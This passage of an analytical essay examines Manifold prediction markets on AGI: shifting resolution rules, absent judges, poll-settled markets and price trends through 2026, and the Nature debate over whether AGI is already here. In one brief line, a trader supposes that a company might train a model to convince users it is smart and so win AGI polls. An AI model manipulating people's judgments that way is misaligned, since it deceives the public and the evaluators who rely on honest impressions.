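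The baseline, dreev's own market, had 40 traders and a trading volume of about Ṁ7,200 in October 2025, compared with 341 traders and Ṁ290,000 on RemNi's "before 2026" question alone. In the market's description, dreev still called the definition "a work in progress" and told people in capital letters not to trade yet, but was trading in it himself.

The definition had already changed several times. In an earlier version on Manifold, the adversarial Turing test was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". After traders objected, dreev made it neither necessary nor sufficient and put more weight on remote work. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human does not count. In April 2025 he suggested requiring that employers hiring for remote work prefer an AI at almost every combination of price and quality, leaving aside legal, ethical and publicity reasons to choose a person.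 A week later he recommended a Google DeepMind paper with three levels, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", but did not say which level to use. An automatic summary on the page presented the paper's criteria as adopted, although the description included a warning not to trust such summaries.

Some traders thought that the creator of a market this subjective should not bet in it, and one withdrew a bet because any set of criteria would leave room for judgment. dreev replied that a creator who is open about his reasoning is better than one who doesn't trade but writes vague rules. He promised to listen to objections and to let someone else make the final decision if needed. This is a reasonable defense of his own market, where people could read the warnings before they bet. It is weaker for RemNi's series, whose traders had bought shares under another person's rules and now needed dreev's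 market to resolve YES before they could win. However, the new rule was stricter than the Turing test, as many of them had asked.

The decision did not affect the first two questions, on AGI before 2024 and before 2025, which had both resolved NO by April 2025. By the series' standard, then, neither GPT-4 nor any other model announced by the end of 2024 was AGI. The "before 2026" question almost certainly resolved NO too. It traded at 1.1% at the start of November 2025, and the "before 2027" question was still trading at 3% in May 2026, which would have made no sense if AGI had already arrived.

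### Bad wording and missing judges

RemNi's wording was unclear from the start about how well or by what means an AI had to learn. RemNi's absence made the problem much worse. The creator could have settled whether notes counted in a single comment, but traders and moderators with mana at stake had to argue about it instead. The market on whether OpenAI would hint at AGI also had unclear wording and an absent creator. On the weak-AGI market, the judge was still there and answered questions, so the trouble came from the wording, in which vicli had combined four tests with the opinion of unnamed experts.

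A creator who stays involved and states the task precisely can avoid most of these disputes. In Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, the creator listed some tasks and set the resolution by when a single AI could do more than five of them without elaborate prompting. They promised to keep less than Ṁ50 in the market and to post the AI's answers on request. In November 2025 the answer "before 2026" resolved YES and "before 2025" resolved NO. By this standard AGI arrived in 2025, a year in which RemNi's traders had almost ruled it out. But the standard was one person's list of tasks, which is much narrower than the full range of human ability.

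The user singer let people bet on the definition itself. Manifold's *What is the best definition of AGI?* invited them to add their own answers, and a poll at the end of 2024 was to choose the winner. These were some of the prices that December:

| Answer | Price |
|---|---|
| A system that can follow and apply any instructions an average human can | 34% |
| An AI that outperforms humans on all cognitive tasks | 16% |
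| An AI that outperforms an average human at most tasks | 16% |
| The definition in OpenAI's charter | 2% |
| "An individual's total gross income minus specific deductions" | 2% |
| "ChatGPT 4" | 1.9% |

The 1.9% for the answer "ChatGPT 4" was the market's estimate of its chance of winning a poll, not of the chance that GPT-4 was AGI. The market had only 37 traders. They gave "ChatGPT 4" about the same chance as the joke answer about adjusted gross income, an American tax term with the same initials, and gave OpenAI's definition no better chance. One trader doubted that a winning definition would be much use, since a system could meet none of the popular ones and still take people's jobs.

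## Questions settled by a vote, and what the prices show

Some creators on Manifold let the site's users vote on whether AGI exists. The outcome then doesn't depend on one person's judgment, but traders have to guess how voters will understand the word AGI months or years later.

### A remark about an hour's conversation

One such market came out of an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, when he expected roughly human-level AI. Amodei said it depended on the threshold, but that in two or three years someone might talk to a model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought the main thing that could prevent this was a slowdown for safety reasons.

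Amodei expected other thresholds to come later, because a model that good at conversation might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Patel asked why a model that could pass for an educated person couldn't replace one at work. Amodei replied that AI research needs a model strong enough to speed up the thousand best experts, so being better than the average person at every task might not help much. Companies also take time to work out how to use even a capable chatbot.

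Amodei did not use the word AGI in this answer. The Manifold user SneakySly added it in the market *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"...*, which set a deadline of December 31, 2025. After the market closed, SneakySly would run a one-week poll asking whether such an AGI currently existed. The market would resolve YES if the poll came out YES, and NO otherwise.

The added word made a YES harder to justify. Amodei had described the impression a model makes in conversation, while many traders took AGI to mean the full range of human abilities. One trader suggested the title should have said "an AI", because a YES for "an AGI" would be much more contentious. Another quoted Amodei's remark and asked whether the poll would mention it or ask the question alone. The educational standard was vague too. Someone who asked whether a high-school graduate counted was told that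 the standard meant the median American, subject to the voters' interpretation.

In early 2025 traders argued about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. One pointed out that it had beaten the best human score on a Turkish medical exam. In reply to a claim that AGI clearly existed already, someone else asked how many l's are in "allele", since language models often miscounted letters. Commenters later cited counting small objects in a photo and piloting a drone as tasks that language models did badly or not at all.

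Some traders thought more about the voters than about the models. One bought NO because they believed AI would be good enough but too few people would admit it. Another wondered whether a company might train a model to convince users it was smart. Such a model could win votes without being much more capable.

The price was 24% when an early trader commented on it, no later than February 2024. By February 2025, when the market had 243 traders, it had reached 57%. It fell to 43% in April, recovered to 49% in May, and was down to 7% by December, when the market had 280 traders. Traders therefore expected the vote, due in January 2026, to settle the question as NO. The result of the vote is uncertain.

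### Monthly and yearly polls

The user SteveSokolowski polled Manifold users monthly on whether weak AGI existed. He did not define AGI, specifying only that a "weak" system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. In mid-2024, a third of respondents said yes. GPT-4 and its close relatives were then among the best models available, so this is about the closest Manifold users came to voting on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

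The polls also determined the outcome of Manifold's *Will six months or fewer elapse...*, a market on how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. SteveSokolowski planned to run a second monthly poll, on superintelligence, starting in September 2024. The market would resolve YES if a majority recognized superintelligence before a majority recognized AGI, or within six months afterward. He considered a community consensus more scientific than one person's criteria.

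By his trend line, a majority of respondents in February 2025 would say that weak AGI existed. It is uncertain whether that happened. A trend through a few monthly results is a poor basis for a forecast, because respondents choose to take part and may be different people each month. If later results showed that the share saying yes had dropped below a third while models improved, that would be decent evidence that people had become stricter about the term, provided that the same sort of people kept voting.

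ScroogeMcDuck's Manifold market *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* used a yearly poll instead. Each January, users would vote on whether there had been AGI in the previous year, and the market would resolve to the first year that got more than 50%. ScroogeMcDuck wanted to see which meaning of AGI people would converge on without prescribing one. Manifold's *When artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, what will be true?* also left AGI to be defined when the market resolved.

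In April 2025 ScroogeMcDuck's market gave 2025 a 17% chance of being the first such year and 2024 a 4% chance. ScroogeMcDuck had taken a break from the site by then, so another user, SaviorofPlant, had created the poll about 2024. By December 2025 the price for 2025 had fallen to 3%, and Manifold still listed the market as open at the same prices in April 2026. That suggests no poll had yet produced a majority, though possibly nobody was keeping track while the creator was away. One or two people could easily have caused the drop from 17% to 3%, since the number of traders rose only from five to six.

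### Did the standard rise?

Around May 2024, a trader on SneakySly's market predicted that the AI of late 2025 would count as AGI to people in 2024, but that by late 2025 people would say it wasn't true AGI. The market's price later fell from 57% to 7%, which seems to fit the prediction, since models were improving all year.

The price also depended heavily on who decided the outcome and under what rule. In April 2025, SneakySly's market stood at 43%, while RemNi's market on AGI before 2026, which moderators would judge, stood at 5%. vicli's market on weak AGI, which relied on expert opinion, had been at 29% the month before. All three had the same deadline and concerned the same models. Different traders may explain some of the gap between 43% and 5%, but most of it reflects what traders expected to count as AGI in each market.

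This shows that several standards existed at once, but only a change over time could show that the standard rose. Prices fall anyway as a deadline approaches and nothing happens, which explains some of the change. If traders think an AGI has the same chance *h* of appearing each month, the price with *t* months left should be 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. RemNi's question about AGI before 2027 stood at 19% in April 2025, with about 20 months left, which makes *h* about 1%. At that rate, the price should have been about 7% in May 2026, with seven or eight months left, but it was 3% on Manifold.

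| Market | April 2025 | Later price | Later price if only the deadline mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As smart as a "generally educated human" by the end of 2025 | 43% | 7% (December 2025) | about 6% at the start of the month |
| AGI before 2026 | 5% | 1.1% (November 2025) | about 1% |
| AGI before 2027 | 19% | 3% (May 2026) | about 7% |

The deadline alone could therefore explain the fall in the two markets about 2025. Starting the calculation from SneakySly's February or May price instead gives 8% or 9% for the start of December, which is also close to the actual price. But the calculation assumes that traders were waiting for a new system. Those who believed that o1 already qualified were waiting only for the vote, so the approaching deadline gave them no reason to sell.

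The price for AGI before 2027 fell further than the approaching deadline can explain. It was 5% on Manifold in February 2026, when the same calculation gives about 10%. In the comments, one trader blamed fading enthusiasm, saying that expectations were very high after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but sank once people used models such as GPT-5 and found them less impressive than company leaders had promised. Few customers had tried these models at their most powerful settings. A follow-up comment pointed out that the price had dropped before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Enthusiasm could still have faded by then, since it began with the announcement, but disappointment with GPT-5 came too late to explain the first part of the drop.

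Other evidence also points to a change of mood. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that o1 and o3 led many people to expect AGI soon, but that in the second half of 2025 the expected dates moved back, ending up later than they had been before the reasoning models. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, includes one of the more extravagant early forecasts, a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. People can lower their forecasts after such disappointments without changing what they mean by AGI.

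The other explanation in the comments was that RemNi had left and moderators would judge more conservatively. The timing fits, since RemNi had deleted the account by March 2025, and the moderators' rule of November 2025 was strict. If this explanation is right, the change of judge raised the standard, and would have done so even if the models had stayed the same. But it can't explain why SneakySly's market also fell between February and April, because a poll was going to settle that market.

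Markets with later dates moved too. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey from February 2025, found that Manifold gave about even odds of AGI before 2028, while Metaculus gave even odds before mid-2030. By April, RemNi's question about AGI before 2028 was at 34%, and late in the year The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. On Metaculus, which has detailed written criteria, the median forecast in July 2026 was November 2030, only a few months later than at the start of 2025. This might mean that expectations about the technology changed less than expectations about who would decide what counts as AGI. The evidence is weak, though, because the Manifold figures may come from different markets, and Metaculus's forecast could have moved later and then back in the meantime.

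Voting has its own problems. One early trader was confident that the answer to SneakySly's question would be NO but didn't trust a poll to get it right. The rules didn't stop traders from voting on questions they had bet mana on. ScroogeMcDuck did promise to exclude votes from bots and to consult the moderators about manipulation.

The price of a vote-settled market can't show whether the standard for AGI rose, because it combines two chances. Let *c* be the chance that some system will be capable enough by the deadline, and *v* the chance that a majority of voters will then call it AGI. If voters never give the label to a system that falls short, the price should be *c* × *v*.

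| Invented case | *c* | *v* | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| December, if traders have lost faith in the models | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| December, if traders expect stricter voters | 90% | 8% | 7% |

The real prices of 57% and 7% put some limits on *c* and *v*. Neither can exceed 100%, so both must have been at least 57% when the price was 57%. When the price was 7%, at least one must have been about 26% or lower, since two larger chances would multiply to more than 7%. At least one of them therefore fell by more than half during 2025, but the prices don't show which.

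It depends partly on what "capable enough" means. If it means Amodei's hour of conversation, *c* was probably high by December, since GPT-4.5 had usually passed for human in five-minute chats that spring. The low price would then have come mostly from the voters. But GPT-5 was far from meeting the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, so by that standard *c* was close to zero, and people could have voted NO without becoming stricter. That definition dates from 2025, however, so it can't show what people would have accepted in 2023.

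The best test would be to ask similar groups of people every year whether one fixed model, such as GPT-4, is AGI. These polls instead asked about whatever models existed at the time, so better models and stricter voters would push the results in opposite directions.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Some people tried to keep the standard for AGI from shifting by applying an older one. The LessWrong post *AGI is Here*, from February 2026, describes what its author would probably have expected of AGI back in 2018: an AI that can think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. The post concludes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, both released that month, met this standard, and calls them "minimum viable AGI". It attributes their inability to make a peanut butter sandwich to the lack of a suitable robot.

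If this is right, people who still said no had probably raised their standard for AGI. But the author reconstructed the 2018 criteria from memory after using the models, which makes it easy to remember a standard that the models meet. The post also gives few examples, and the author later described it as a judgment from long experience rather than a rigorous argument. One reader objected that the models were much less competent outside coding. Another considered an AI narrow if there was even one computer task that a typical person could do and it couldn't. A third thought the models were still far from replacing office workers because they could do only about 12 hours' worth of human work without help and had no good way to keep learning.

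A more careful argument appeared in Nature the same month. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, started from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argued that people should judge machines by the same kind of evidence they use for one another. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. As Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, the four researchers arranged the evidence in tiers:

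- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They thought the best models had reached the first two levels, and that the third was too much to ask because hardly any humans reach it. They also said AGI shouldn't require perfect reliability or instant learning, and complained that industry leaders often judge AI by whether it is profitable. In effect, they argued that people demand more of machines than of each other. That doesn't show the demands have grown since 2023, because the double standard could have existed all along.

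Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of stored answers could produce the right behavior without any intelligence, so it matters how a system arrives at its output. People reasonably infer intelligence from another person's answers because they already know that a human brain produced them. Daniel Story found it inconsistent that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do yet dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favor of humans, since some human tasks involve movement. Will Conner thought they had dealt too quickly with the idea that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. They had replied to that idea that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question.

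Vannacci (2026) replied in Nature, in *AI and the human mind*, that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behavior, so there is no need to infer intelligence. By this standard, establishing AGI would require evidence of behavior that the mechanism can't explain. This requirement is odd because a fully understood machine could never meet it, whatever it did. Maudlin makes a better objection, asking only that people take the mechanism into account. The mechanism is also less well understood than Vannacci implies. Leon Bergen, one of the original article's four authors, told the university that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

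None of this did much to raise the price of YES on Manifold, where the market on AGI before 2027 fell slightly between February and May 2026. But a trader could agree with the whole article and still bet NO, because the moderators' rule required a YES to meet a different and stricter definition. The low price is therefore evidence about that definition more than about the article's argument.

It also predates GPT-6 Astra by months. According to Forrester, a consultancy, Astra could teach itself to solve unfamiliar puzzles in the ARC benchmark, but only with a special memory system from OpenAI, and it lost what it had learned when the run ended. Astra could also clarify a person's goals through conversation, though unreliably. It did not negotiate trade-offs or adapt to someone's preferences over months, as a colleague would.

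Forrester published its definition of AGI and announced 13 months later that Astra met it, accusing the industry of having stretched the term for years. The definition has stages, and the first requires much less than the drop-in remote worker that dreev had in mind. Keeping a definition fixed prevents the standard from rising, but it can't show that the standard was set at the right level to begin with.
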